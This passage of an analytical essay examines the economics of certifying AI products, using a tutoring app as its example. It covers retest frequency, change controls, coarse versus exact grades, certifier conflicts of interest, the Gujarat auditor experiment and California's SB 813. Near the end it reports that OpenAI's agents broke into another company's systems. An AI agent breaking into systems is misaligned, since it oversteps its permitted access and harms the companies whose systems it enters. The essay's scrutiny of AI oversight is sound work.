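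Suppose the tutoring company updates its model every two months, starting on the day the certificate begins. If the certifier tests the app that day and repeats the full test every year, it tests the versions released in months 0, 12 and 24. Each version is in use for two months, so pupils use a tested version for six of the certificate's 36 months and an untested one for the other 30 (83%).

With quarterly tests, the certifier examines the app in months 0, 3, 6 and 9 of a one-year certificate. The versions tested in months 0 and 6 stay in use for two months after the test, while those tested in months 3 and 9 are already a month old and are replaced a month later. Even with this timing, which is the most favourable, a tested version is in use for only half the year. If tests fall at random points between updates, an untested version is in use for an average of 67% of the year with quarterly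 tests and 92% with annual ones.

These figures are high, but an untested version may be safe. The risk to pupils depends on how often an update introduces a fault and how long the fault lasts. Suppose that 5% of updates make the app unsafe until the next full test, which always finds the fault, and that the company then repairs it immediately.

| Full test of the app | Time on an untested version | Time the app is unsafe |
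|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 50% | 2.5% |
| Every 12 months | 83% | 12% |
| Once, at the start of 3 years | 94% | 33% |

The last row matters because UL's annual surveillance may be only a review of procedures. If UL doesn't test the app again during the three years, a fault introduced by an early update can remain until the certificate expires, and later updates can add more.

The gap between tests also weakens the company's reason to keep the app safe. Suppose the mark is worth $100,000 a year, and the company skips a safety check on the update in month 2, which turns out to be unsafe. With annual tests, the company keeps the mark for another ten months and earns about $83,000 from it before anyone finds the fault, compared with one month and about $8,000 with quarterly tests. Until then, the company benefits from the mark as much as it would if the update were safe, so the false pass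 rate for the unsafe version is in effect 100%.

Quarterly testing still leaves open what happens after a bad result. Fin writes that the certificate stays valid only if testing is done at least every three months. The standard requires companies to test, but its list of requirements sets no failure rate that an agent must stay below. For tests of resistance to attack, companies should have a process for acting on the findings, for example by giving each problem an owner and a deadline. Zeltser writes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. A buyer who relies on the label alone could miss a serious fault that the tests had already found.

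### Whether change controls fill the gap

An outside body can't test every version of a product that changes every two months, let alone every week, but the company can. Certifiers therefore take the reasonable approach of checking that the company tests its updates before release and reports the important ones. UL's terms for ISO/IEC 42001 require the company to have documented procedures for managing changes and to notify UL before it deploys any material change, including a change of model or training data. AIUC-1 requires internal tests before deployment and a named person accountable for approving each type of change that needs review.

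The arithmetic supports this reply if the company's own tests are good. Suppose they stop four out of five bad updates, so that only 1% of updates make the app unsafe instead of 5%. With a full outside test every year, the app is then unsafe 2.5% of the time, the same as with quarterly outside tests and no internal ones. With no outside retest for three years, the internal tests cut the figure from 33% to about 8%. A certifier that could get companies to test this well would do more for pupils than one that only moved from annual to quarterly tests.

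But an auditor who reads the company's test records learns that the tests took place, though perhaps not how many bad updates they stop. The company may also use the same questions as the certifier, in which case both will miss the same faults. The certifier could measure how well the internal tests work by giving the company several versions of the app with hidden faults and counting how many it catches. That would cost more than reading files, but it would replace the assumed four out of five with a measured rate.

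Change controls also depend on which changes trigger them. AIUC advised the financial regulators that a bank should reassess an AI system after changes such as a new model or model version, different instructions to the model, new tools, wider permissions or a different group of customers. This list is sensible, and it would cover swapping the tutoring app's model. But AIUC-1 leaves the company to document which changes require formal review, and it requires internal testing before deployment only for those changes. A company that classes a new model version as routine could skip the review and the testing until the next quarterly test, unless the auditor objected to the classification.

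UL's rule for product certificates is stricter because it covers every change. It may be too strict to work for software. A company that adjusts its app's instructions several times a week would have to send UL hundreds of notices a year, and would be tempted to report only the changes it considers important.

Companies also have a financial reason not to report changes. Suppose a further assessment costs $15,000 and losing the mark would cost $100,000. A company that cares only about profit will report a change if it thinks UL has more than a 15% chance of discovering an unreported one. If it also fears that the new version might fail, that chance would have to be higher. A yearly audit might well be enough to keep the company honest, but only if the auditor compares its release records with the changes it reported.

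The tutoring app may also start to behave differently if the provider of its underlying language model alters the model, even though the app's maker has changed nothing. The maker can't report a change it doesn't know about, and its internal tests won't catch the problem if they run only when it releases its own updates.

Regular outside tests have an advantage over change controls for faults of this kind, because they examine the app as it is on the day, whoever changed it. They needn't be full assessments. AIUC recommends reassessing only the parts that a change affects, if the institution can show that the rest is untouched. A certifier could likewise run a short automatic test every week on the app that schools use, and require a fuller one when the answers shift. Faults that the weekly questions could detect would then last days rather than months, but the tests wouldn't cover risks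 that the certifier doesn't know how to test.

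## Why certifiers often reveal only pass or fail

A certifier may have the results of thousands of test conversations and know whether an app passed easily or only just, but buyers usually see only the mark. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, looked at 174 voluntary eco-labels in OECD countries and found only five with exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels in their data gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's energy use and likely energy cost.

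Certifiers often reveal only pass or fail partly because they can earn more by revealing less. But even a certifier that cares only about informing the public may have to withhold some information, because otherwise too few companies would apply.

### Selling a certificate that carries no information

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard. In the earlier example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Suppose the certifier gives a certificate to anyone who pays, and buyers believe that uncertified products are worthless. If every seller buys a certificate, certified products have an average quality of 0.5 and sell for that price. A seller without a certificate gets nothing,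 so even the seller of a product worth 0.01 will pay up to 0.5 for one, and the certifier earns 0.5 per product. If certificates showed exact quality, the certifier could earn at most 0.125 per product on the market, by charging half the sellers 0.25 each.

Nobody else gains. Without a certifier, every product would also have sold for 0.5, and the sellers would have kept the money.

The scheme depends on buyers being suspicious of uncertified products. If no seller bought a certificate, buyers would have no reason to think badly of uncertified products, which would sell for 0.5, and the certifier would have no customers. A long-established mark might be able to count on that suspicion, but a new AI mark probably can't.

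The minimal standard matters when some products do more harm than good. Suppose quality is spread evenly from −0.5 to 1 and nobody will buy an uncertified product. A certifier that passes everything can charge each seller 0.25, the average quality. If it rejects the products below zero, it can charge the remaining two-thirds of sellers 0.5 each and earn 0.33 per product on the market. With a pass mark of 0.4, it would earn only 0.28, because it would turn away too many sellers. So it rejects the harmful products and reveals nothing about the rest except that they passed.

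Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, attribute pass-or-fail results to flat fees. Sellers of poor products won't pay a flat fee for a certificate that exposes them, so the certifier has to group them with sellers of better ones. If it could charge more for better results, it could reveal everything and earn just as much. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, US reformers proposed flat, upfront fees for credit ratings because a fee that rises with the rating gives agencies a reason to inflate ratings. In the paper's model, flat fees leave buyers with less information but don't make trade less efficient.

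### When companies choose how safe to be

Lizzeri's certifier can sell an uninformative certificate because quality is fixed. If companies can choose their quality, a mark that anyone can buy gives them no reason to spend money on improving their products. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, by Albano and Lizzeri (1997), models a monopoly certifier in a market where companies make that choice. The certifier makes the market more efficient, but companies still produce lower quality than they would if buyers could see it directly.

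Suppose each point of safety adds $1,000 to what buyers will pay for an app, and unmarked apps earn nothing. Reaching 30, 45 or 90 points costs a skilled developer $5,000, $11,250 or $45,000, and a less skilled developer double that. If buyers could see the scores, the skilled developer would stop at 90 points and the less skilled one at 45, because each further point would cost them more than $1,000.

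The certifier offers a top grade at 90 points and a lower grade for the less skilled developer. It sets the lower grade's fee to take all the profit that developer would make from the grade. But the skilled developer could meet the lower grade at half the cost and would still profit after paying the same fee, so the certifier has to let it make at least that much profit on the top grade.

| Standard for the lower grade | Fee for the lower grade | Fee for the top grade | Certifier's income |
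|---|---|---|---|
| 45 points | $22,500 | $33,750 | $56,250 |
| 30 points | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

When the lower grade is set at 30 points, the skilled developer has less reason to choose it, so the certifier can charge more for the top grade. The certifier earns $3,750 more, and the less skilled developer's app ends up 15 points less safe. Albano and Lizzeri found that a certifier can get the same result in many ways, some with full disclosure and others with only noisy information. Forcing it to publish scores would therefore not necessarily make it set a higher standard.

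### When developers don't know how safe their product is

These models assume that sellers know their own quality, but AI developers often don't. In the earlier testing example, a safe app gave a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000 and an unsafe app in one out of 1,000. Suppose a developer thinks its app is equally likely to be either, and then runs 900 conversations without seeing a harmful answer. It should be about 69% confident that the app is safe. It knows more than a school does, but it could still learn a lot from a longer test.

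*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies sellers in this position. The certifier can induce sellers to reveal what they already know and can also run tests that produce information nobody had. A profit-maximising monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal everything they know but tests too little, even though tests are free in the model.

In the main example, sellers' confidence that their product is good is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Buyers use a product more when they trust it more, as a school might use a tutoring app in more lessons, so the product's value rises more than proportionately with their trust. A product that buyers think has an 80% chance of being good is worth 0.8², or 0.64. The certifier offers the same certificate, without testing, at every price from 0 to 1, and buyers see what each seller paid. A seller who is 80% confident pays 0.64, buyers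 infer its confidence, and the product earns 0.64. The seller wouldn't gain by paying a different price, because the product always earns exactly what the seller paid. A small amount of testing would give sellers a positive reason to choose honestly. The certifier earns 0.33 on average, compared with 0.25 for a certificate that carries no information.

Perfect tests of every product would raise the average value created from 0.33 to 0.5. But a seller with almost no hope of passing will pay almost nothing for a test, so the certifier would have to offer the tests for free to attract every seller. Even the most profitable fee, which would keep less confident sellers out, would earn the certifier only about 0.22.

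A certifier could instead offer cheap tests only to sellers who doubt their products. But confident sellers would want these tests too, since they are more likely to pass, and the certifier would have to cut the price of its other certificates to keep them from switching. So the products that get too little testing are mainly those their makers doubt. When information is valuable enough, the certifier tests the most promising products perfectly and the others only partly. For AI safety, the doubtful products should get the most testing, since those are the ones a school would most want independently tested.

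None of the AI marks described so far involves selling certificates at a range of prices without testing, and no AI certifier has a monopoly. Celik and Strausz's finding also depends on fees that don't vary with the test result. Still, AI certifiers that mostly review a company's own records loosely resemble the certifier in their model, because they add little new testing. But these reviewers can check documents, whereas the model's certifier can learn what sellers know only from what the sellers choose to buy. Celik and Strausz suggest minimum standards for tests as a remedy, but warn that these might discourage sellers of weaker products from applying.

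A certifier can profit even when the seller knows no more than buyers do. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) models a seller who can have a product tested privately and then pay to disclose the score. Buyers who see no score can't tell whether the product did badly or was never tested, so they offer less for it. The seller is therefore under pressure to buy a test, even though it would be better off on average if nobody expected one. The certifier can take a large share of the sale value with a noisy test whose information has no social value. A profitable certification business is therefore weak evidence that certification helps anyone else.

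### How a coarse grade can inform buyers better

Harbaugh and Rasmusen consider a certifier that wants only to inform the public. Suppose products score from 0 to 100, buyers pay for the score they expect, and applying costs a company the value of 40 points. If the certifier publishes exact scores, companies apply only if their product scores above 80, twice the cost, as in the earlier fee example. The maker of a product scoring 60 therefore doesn't apply. If the certifier instead sets a pass mark of 50 and publishes no scores, buyers value marked products at 75 and unmarked ones at 25. The mark then raises the value of the product scoring 60 by 50 points, so its maker applies.

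Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, which gives exact scores to the top products and a plain pass to those in the middle. The table shows how each scheme performs in this example. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between a product's score and buyers' estimate of it. Without certification, it would be 29 points.

| Scheme | Share certified if applying costs 10 | Typical error | Share certified if applying costs 40 | Typical error |
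|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 80% | 2.6 points | 20% | 21 points |
| Pass/fail at 50 | 50% | 14 points | 50% | 14 points |
| Honors | 90% | 1.3 points | 60% | 10 points |

Pass/fail informs buyers better than exact scores once applying costs more than about 31 points. The honors scheme informs them better than either here, but pass/fail can be the best of the three when good products are rare and applying is expensive. *Certification Design with Common Values* similarly argues that a regulator could get more information to the market by making profit-seeking certifiers' tests less informative, because more sellers would get certified and disclose their results.

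This is a good argument for coarse AI marks if the cost of an assessment keeps many developers away. But it covers only how marks sort products, because the model treats each product's quality as fixed. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also say that their model doesn't suit cases where a single fault, such as a hazardous chemical, should be enough to fail a product. Several AI risks are like this. For example, a tutoring app that leaks pupils' conversations should fail even if its content filtering is excellent.

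Pass/fail marks look less attractive when companies choose the test themselves. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) models sellers who don't know their own quality, choose a test and can hide a bad result. These sellers tend to choose pass/fail tests that are too easy. Suppose scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half of all sellers have no result to show for innocent reasons, such as an unfinished assessment. The sellers' preferred pass mark is then 41. Buyers value marked products at 71 on average and unmarked ones at 41, so they greatly overestimate a product that passes with a score of 45. A pass mark of 62 would minimise buyers' errors, and a regulator could reduce those errors by requiring a higher standard.

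### What companies do when the line moves

In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) examined the energy use of full-size refrigerators on the US market from 2003 to 2010. Most models clustered just within either the federal minimum standard or the Energy Star requirement. Until 2004, a refrigerator had to use 10% less electricity than the federal limit to earn the label. The requirement rose to 15% that year and to 20% in 2008, and each time the Energy Star cluster moved with it. Manufacturers typically had a year's notice, brought out models that met the new requirement within that year, and later dropped the ones that had lost the label.

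This is strong evidence that companies design products to meet a standard. Energy Star models sold for 1–6% more, which gave manufacturers a reason to qualify for the label. The evidence is weaker on how much energy the label saved, because Houde had no similar market without the label for comparison, and some refrigerators would have become more efficient anyway.

Manufacturers had much less reason to exceed the standard than to meet it, and few models exceeded it unless a stricter requirement was coming. Houde suggests that a pass/fail label can crowd out the most efficient products when enough shoppers rely on it. Manufacturers may also hold back improvements so that the regulator doesn't tighten the standard.

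AI companies might leave a wider margin. A manufacturer can measure a refrigerator's electricity use accurately and aim for the exact requirement, but an AI test involves more luck. Suppose a certifier holds 10,000 conversations and allows three harmful answers, as in the earlier example. An app that averages three harmful answers per 10,000 conversations would fail about 35% of the time, compared with 2% for an app that averages one. A company that wants to be confident of passing therefore needs its app to average fewer than three.

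eBay provides evidence on a much stricter threshold. In 2009 it replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that required fewer complaints and low ratings, and the share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, compared about 400 product categories, some of which lost far more of their badges than others. They measured quality by the share of a seller's transactions that received positive feedback.

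Existing sellers as a whole did not improve significantly more in the categories that lost more badges. The clearest improvement came from sellers who lost the badge and regained it within three months. Over six months, their positive feedback rose by about 1.2 percentage points more in a category where the drop in badges was 10 points larger. Some of this may be luck, because the researchers selected these sellers partly by their later success. Sellers who lost the badge and didn't soon regain it showed no significant improvement in the first six months, but they improved significantly later, as did sellers who had kept it.

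The stricter badge also changed who entered the market. In the more affected categories, new sellers were better on average, and more of them were at the top or bottom of the quality range and fewer in the middle. Hui and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement among new sellers came from different sellers entering rather than from sellers changing their behaviour. They also estimate, very roughly, that buyers' gains from trade rose by about 2%.

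eBay's badge differed from an AI mark in important ways. eBay already had the transaction data and awarded the badge itself, so sellers didn't have to pay for an assessment. Top Rated Sellers also received a 20% discount on eBay's sales fee and better positions in search results. The sellers who worked to regain the badge may have cared more about these benefits than about the label.

### Pass/fail, tiers or scores for an AI product

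Suppose 100 tutoring apps have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the test is perfect and free, and schools will pay a developer an extra $400 for each point of safety they expect. With a pass mark of 60, the average marked app scores 50 points more than the average unmarked one, so the mark is worth $20,000. With tiers at 60 and 80, reaching the first tier is worth $16,000 and reaching the second is worth another $8,000. If the certifier publishes scores, each extra point is worth $400. The table shows how many points of safety developers would add in total, assuming schools' expectations don't change as apps improve.

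| What schools see | Points added if each costs $1,000 | Points added if each costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at 60 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Tiers at 60 and 80 | 160 | 3,200 |
| Exact scores | 0 | 5,000 |

When improvement is cheap, publishing scores works best because every developer has a reason to keep improving. When it is expensive, scores don't motivate developers, because nobody will spend $1,000 to earn $400. With only a pass or fail result, a developer just below the pass mark will spend up to $20,000 to cross it. That is more than the improvement is worth to schools, but it may still be worthwhile if the app's faults also harm people whose interests don't affect the price. The best format depends partly on how much developers would have to spend, so a scheme owner could ask applicants what it cost them to fix the faults that the tests found.

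Exact scores can also suggest differences that don't exist. If two apps each give one harmful answer per 10,000 conversations on average, and a certifier tests each with 10,000 conversations, their scores will differ about 69% of the time. A school might pick the app with no harmful answers over the one with two, although they are equally safe. A certifier that publishes scores should show the margin of error, or use bands wide enough that chance rarely moves an app from one to another.

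For a tutoring app, a sensible scheme might combine the formats. It could set a separate pass mark for each serious hazard, so that a good result on one couldn't offset a failure on another, and add a higher tier for apps that clear them all comfortably. Detailed results could go to school districts with staff who can interpret them. For example, a district could ask an app's maker for its UL assessment report before buying. The certifier could also raise the pass marks every year, with notice. Energy Star has raised its requirements too, but less often.

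A scheme with tiers also needs a rule about whether to publish refusals. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) describe sellers who apply first to a demanding certifier that keeps rejections secret and then, if rejected, to an easier one. Buyers who notice the delay may become suspicious, but others can't tell a rejected product from one whose maker applied only to the easier certifier. The same could happen within a single AI scheme if a developer's app fails the top tier and the developer then applies for the one below. Publishing refusals would tell schools about the failure, but it would also make developers warier of applying, especially those unsure how safe their app is.

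## Who pays the certifier and who checks its work

The certifiers in the examples so far honestly report what they find. But most certifiers are paid by the company they assess, an arrangement called seller-pays, so they can lose money by refusing the mark. UL Solutions, for example, charges for the first assessment and then for surveillance each year. If it refuses a company the mark, it doesn't get the surveillance fees.

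### How a client can bend a verdict

Suppose a certifier makes a $5,000 profit on a first assessment and on each yearly audit after that. A client that passes and stays for five more years brings in $30,000 in profit, while one that fails and leaves brings in $5,000. The certifier therefore loses $25,000 by refusing the mark, even though no fee in the contract depends on the result, and it would lose more if the contract included a bonus for a pass.

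Selling other services to an applicant can bias a certifier more than the certificate fee does. A firm that earns $200,000 a year by advising a company has a strong reason not to fail that company's product. It may also have to assess its own advice. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helps design the controls it then reviews. AIUC comes close to this when it helps applicants fix their safeguards before it tests them. A separate audit firm reviews the evidence, which reduces the risk, but AIUC decides which firms may do so.

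A certifier can favour a client without lying. Suppose its rule allows three harmful answers in 10,000 test conversations, and a tutoring app gives five. If the tester decides that two of the five were clumsy rather than harmful, the app passes.

Some leniency may not destroy the mark's value. In the earlier example, the test passed 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, the premium was $100,000, and making the product safe cost $50,000. If the certifier also certifies 30% of the products that fail the test, the pass rates rise to 96.5% and 37%. Making the product safe then raises the chance of certification by 59.5 percentage points, which is worth $59,500 on average, so the company still does it. If the certifier certifies half of the failures, the gap shrinks to 42.5 points, worth $42,500, and the company no longer spends the $50,000 to make the product safe.

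### When future income keeps a certifier honest

A certifier also has a reason to refuse bad products, because a mark that buyers distrust is worth nothing to applicants. Roland Strausz modelled in 2005 when this reason is strong enough to keep the certifier honest, and *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) summarises and builds on his model. In the paper's version, the certifier can secretly offer a company a favourable certificate in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the product's true quality after using it. If the certificate was false, they stop trusting the certifier, which then earns nothing. The certifier therefore weighs one bribe against all its future profits.

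Buyers of AI products may never find out, so the chance of exposure also matters. The table assumes a bribe of $100,000 (the whole premium in the example above) and a certifier that discounts future profits by 10% a year.

| Certifier's yearly profit | Value of its future profits | Chance of exposure needed to keep it honest |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| $500,000 | $5 million | 2% |
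| $2 million | $20 million | 0.5% |

A large certifier would be foolish to risk its business for one bribe, but it could sell many false passes. Forty would bring in $4 million, and even the largest certifier in the table would then have a financial reason to stay honest only if the chance of exposure were at least 20%. For a harm that builds up slowly, such as a loss of learning, that chance may be close to zero, and the prospect of losing future income would then not deter cheating.

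Strausz also found that a certifier may have to charge more than the most profitable fee to stay credible. The earlier market, in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, shows why. If one seller arrives each year and the certifier charges 0.25, the certifier earns an average of 0.125 a year. A seller with a worthless product could sell it for 0.25 uncertified, or for 1 with a false certificate of perfect quality, so the seller would pay a bribe of up to 0.75, equal to six years of the certifier's honest profit.

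If the fee rises to 0.29, fewer sellers certify. The uncertified group then includes some better products, so its price rises to 0.29 and the largest bribe falls to 0.71. Yearly profit falls only slightly, to 0.122, so the bribe is now worth 5.8 years' profit, a small improvement. But at a fee of 0.1, the largest bribe is worth more than 11 years' profit. A scheme owner that forces certifiers to charge low fees, perhaps to attract small developers, may make them easier to corrupt.

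Pollrich and Wagner add that a certifier can protect itself from bribery by revealing less. If it gives the top grade to only some good products and groups the rest with bad ones, the difference in value between the two grades shrinks, and companies will pay smaller bribes for the top one. In their model, a certifier that cares a great deal about the future can publish exact results and stay honest, but one that cares only moderately has to publish less precise results to do so.

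This is another reason for coarse marks, but it applies mainly to large frauds. In the example of the 100 tutoring apps with scores from 0 to 100, schools pay $400 per expected point. The maker of an app that scores 0 would gain $40,000 from a false perfect score, but only $20,000 from a false pass if the pass mark is 60. The maker of an app that scores 59 would gain $400 from one extra point if the certifier publishes scores, but $20,000 if it publishes only passes. A tester can add that point by marking a few answers leniently, so pass/fail marks may encourage the kind of favour that is hardest to detect.

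### Whether buyers should pay instead

In *Certification and Market Transparency*, Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that letting buyers pay the certifier would usually leave them knowing less, even though it is the obvious remedy if the applicant's money is the problem. They compare two markets that differ only in who decides whether to buy a certificate, and they assume that the certifier is honest in both.

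In the model, when sellers can buy certification, only the seller of a good product does, so buyers correctly infer that an uncertified product is bad. When buyers have to pay for certification instead, the lack of a certificate means only that nobody checked the product, so buyers can't infer anything about it.

The second difference is in the certifier's incentives. Suppose a good app is worth 100 to a school, a bad one is worth 20, and the app costs 60. A school that thinks the app has an even chance of being good would expect to break even by buying without a check. With a reliable check it would buy only a good app, for an expected gain of 20, so it would pay up to 20 for the check. A school that is already 90% sure the app is good, or 90% sure it is bad, would pay only 4. A certifier that sells to schools therefore earns most when they are most uncertain, and Stahl and Strausz show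 that it would set the price of its check to keep them uncertain. At that price, makers of bad products are tempted to charge as much as makers of good ones and hope that the buyer doesn't check.

The certifier also earns more in the model when sellers pay, which may explain why this arrangement is so common. Having buyers pay can still be better for society if someone subsidises the certifier to sell below cost.

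Cost supports their conclusion, because one school can't spend $20,000 to check an app for 1,000 pupils, but the app's maker can spread that expense over all its customers.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the certifier is honest, though. Stahl and Strausz defend this assumption by noting that the maker of a bad product would like to bribe the certifier no matter who pays the fee. That is true of bribes, but who pays matters more when the certifier wants repeat business. A certifier paid by schools loses customers if they find it unreliable, while one paid by developers can lose business for being strict.

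Changing who pays doesn't stop the seller from manipulating the test. Stiftung Warentest, a German product tester with state funding, used to order products directly from manufacturers, but it found that they had tampered with the samples and now buys from shops. An AI certifier could likewise open an ordinary school account instead of testing a version that the developer has prepared.

### Why a rule on fees may change little

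Regulators could instead let sellers keep paying certifiers but require flat fees, as US reformers proposed for credit rating agencies. But the model by Pollrich and Strausz described earlier suggests that this alone would change little, because a certifier that can't charge more for better results can earn just as much by revealing less.

The argument fails if the certifier can't change what it reveals, for instance because the scheme owner prescribes the format of the results. The model also leaves out dishonest certifiers, so it doesn't rule out that flat fees reduce inflated results, as the reformers intended. A ban on fees that depend on the result is probably still worth having, but it should come with a rule on what the certifier must publish. The ban also wouldn't remove the $25,000 of repeat business in the first example.

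### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a more thorough reform. The Indian state of Gujarat required some factories to submit yearly audits of their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 factories. They left about half of the factories under the existing system and randomly assigned the others to a new one, which made four changes:

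- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool. The fee was high enough to pay for proper measurements, and higher than factories usually paid.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements at randomly chosen factories.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

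Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors reported many readings just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at factories under the new one. So the reform changed how auditors behaved, rather than simply replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

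Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the drop came from factories improving and not from cleaner factories joining the new system.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results. Under random assignment, an auditor could no longer hope to be rehired the next year for pleasing a client. Payment from a common pool stopped the factory from withholding the fee. The higher fee made a real audit affordable, and repeat measurements raised the risk that a false one would be caught. The bonus for accuracy started a year later, but by then auditors had had a year to learn how the repeat checks worked, so comparing the years can't isolate its effect. A scheme that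 copies only the common pool might not get the same results. A fixed fee without repeat checks would give an auditor a reason to do as little as possible, since a careless audit would pay the same as a careful one.

It may also have mattered that the audits were compulsory and that the regulator could punish a factory for pollution, so an honest report had consequences. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI developer that dislikes its assessment can give up the mark.

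Repeat checks are also harder to interpret for AI. An engineer who measures the same chimney soon after an auditor should get a similar reading. But in the earlier test of 900 conversations, an unsafe app passed by luck 41% of the time. Two honest testers would therefore disagree about that app 48% of the time, and a disagreement would be weak evidence that either was lenient. With 10,000 conversations and three harmful answers allowed, they would disagree only about 2% of the time. A scheme owner that wants to catch lenient certifiers needs a long test and a stored copy of the exact version the certifier examined.

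### California's rules for AI verifiers

California adopted a much lighter reform in September 2026. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses.

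A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but it may not agree to terms that make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's designation. It must consider conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports, failure to follow appropriate standards, poor records, weak cybersecurity and other conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity or competence.

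Compared with the Gujarat reform, SB 813 deals with the crudest form of pressure and leaves the others mostly in place. Developers still choose their verifiers and can switch the next year. The law doesn't require anyone to repeat a verifier's tests, and it doesn't mention consulting, although the agency could treat consulting as a conflict of interest. Verifiers must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on their methods, governance and funding, but the report doesn't have to include audit results or the share of companies that passed.

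A lenient verifier therefore mainly risks losing its designation and the income that comes with it. In Strausz's model, that risk deters leniency only if someone is likely to discover it. A verifier whose future profits are worth $1 million will turn down $100,000 for a lenient audit only if it sees at least a 10% chance of losing those profits. The law leaves the agency free to reassess audited systems. Reassessing one in five, for example, would create that 10% chance if a reassessment caught a bad audit at least half the time.

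Developers don't have to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to build or sell AI in California, and a designation doesn't mean the state endorses any AI system. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could put opposing pressures on auditors, because a developer that buys an audit as future evidence will want a favourable one, while the injured person's lawyers will have a reason to check the auditor's work in detail and may be the only people who ever do.

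The companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors more generally and became law on the same day as SB 813, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the law sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A school could use the register to check that an auditor is registered and subject to those standards, but not to check whether the auditor's past verdicts were right.

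### The dispute over SB 813

The version of SB 813 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) analysed in July would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard and a more demanding one for AI systems. The Legislature dropped the commission and both standards in August, so some of the arguments for and against the bill concern powers that the final law doesn't contain.

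Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, argues for such laws in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* on the grounds that government can't keep up with the technology and the industry can't be trusted to "grade its own homework". Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic group, supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as complementary measures. In the committee's analysis, it praises a market-based design in which the state sets goals and accredited experts check whether AI systems meet them. The Alliance for Secure AI told the committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI.

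Critics largely accept that last point but draw the opposite conclusion. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, called a state scheme premature because California hadn't decided which uses of AI need an outside check or what the check should cover. It also objected that the bill didn't require verifiers to have any minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. It feared that the clause on court cases would push companies to buy audits defensively, and it asked for a guarantee that nobody could use the lack of an audit to prove negligence. TechNet, another trade group, warned the committee that states could end up with conflicting rules.

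The objection about qualifications is the strongest of these. A state designation will impress buyers whether or not the verifier is competent, and SB 813 leaves the hard decisions to an agency that has yet to make them. The agency can still require accreditation and validated methods, and the law requires it to follow existing audit standards where practicable. Accreditation wouldn't fully solve the problem, since accreditation bodies generally charge the certifiers they approve and so have a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

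The argument for waiting is weaker, because developers are already hiring outside evaluators. The Business Software Alliance would rely instead on risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. These may well make products safer, but they give buyers no outside confirmation.

### Evaluators that depend on access

An evaluator can depend on a company without taking its money. METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit that AI companies provide.

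In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) connected these credits to the debate over SB 813 and noted that the credits paid for using a model from the same family as the agents under investigation.

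The credits were probably less of a problem than they seem. METR spent them on the investigation, so they were more like free use of a laboratory than a fee. The other terms gave OpenAI more influence. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and a later compromise of its own infrastructure fell outside the scope. It could remove any non-public information from the report. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators then changed some of the emphasis and tone.

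METR disclosed all this, having agreed with OpenAI at the outset that it could describe the terms of the work. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the marked redactions. The investigators also admitted they knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings.

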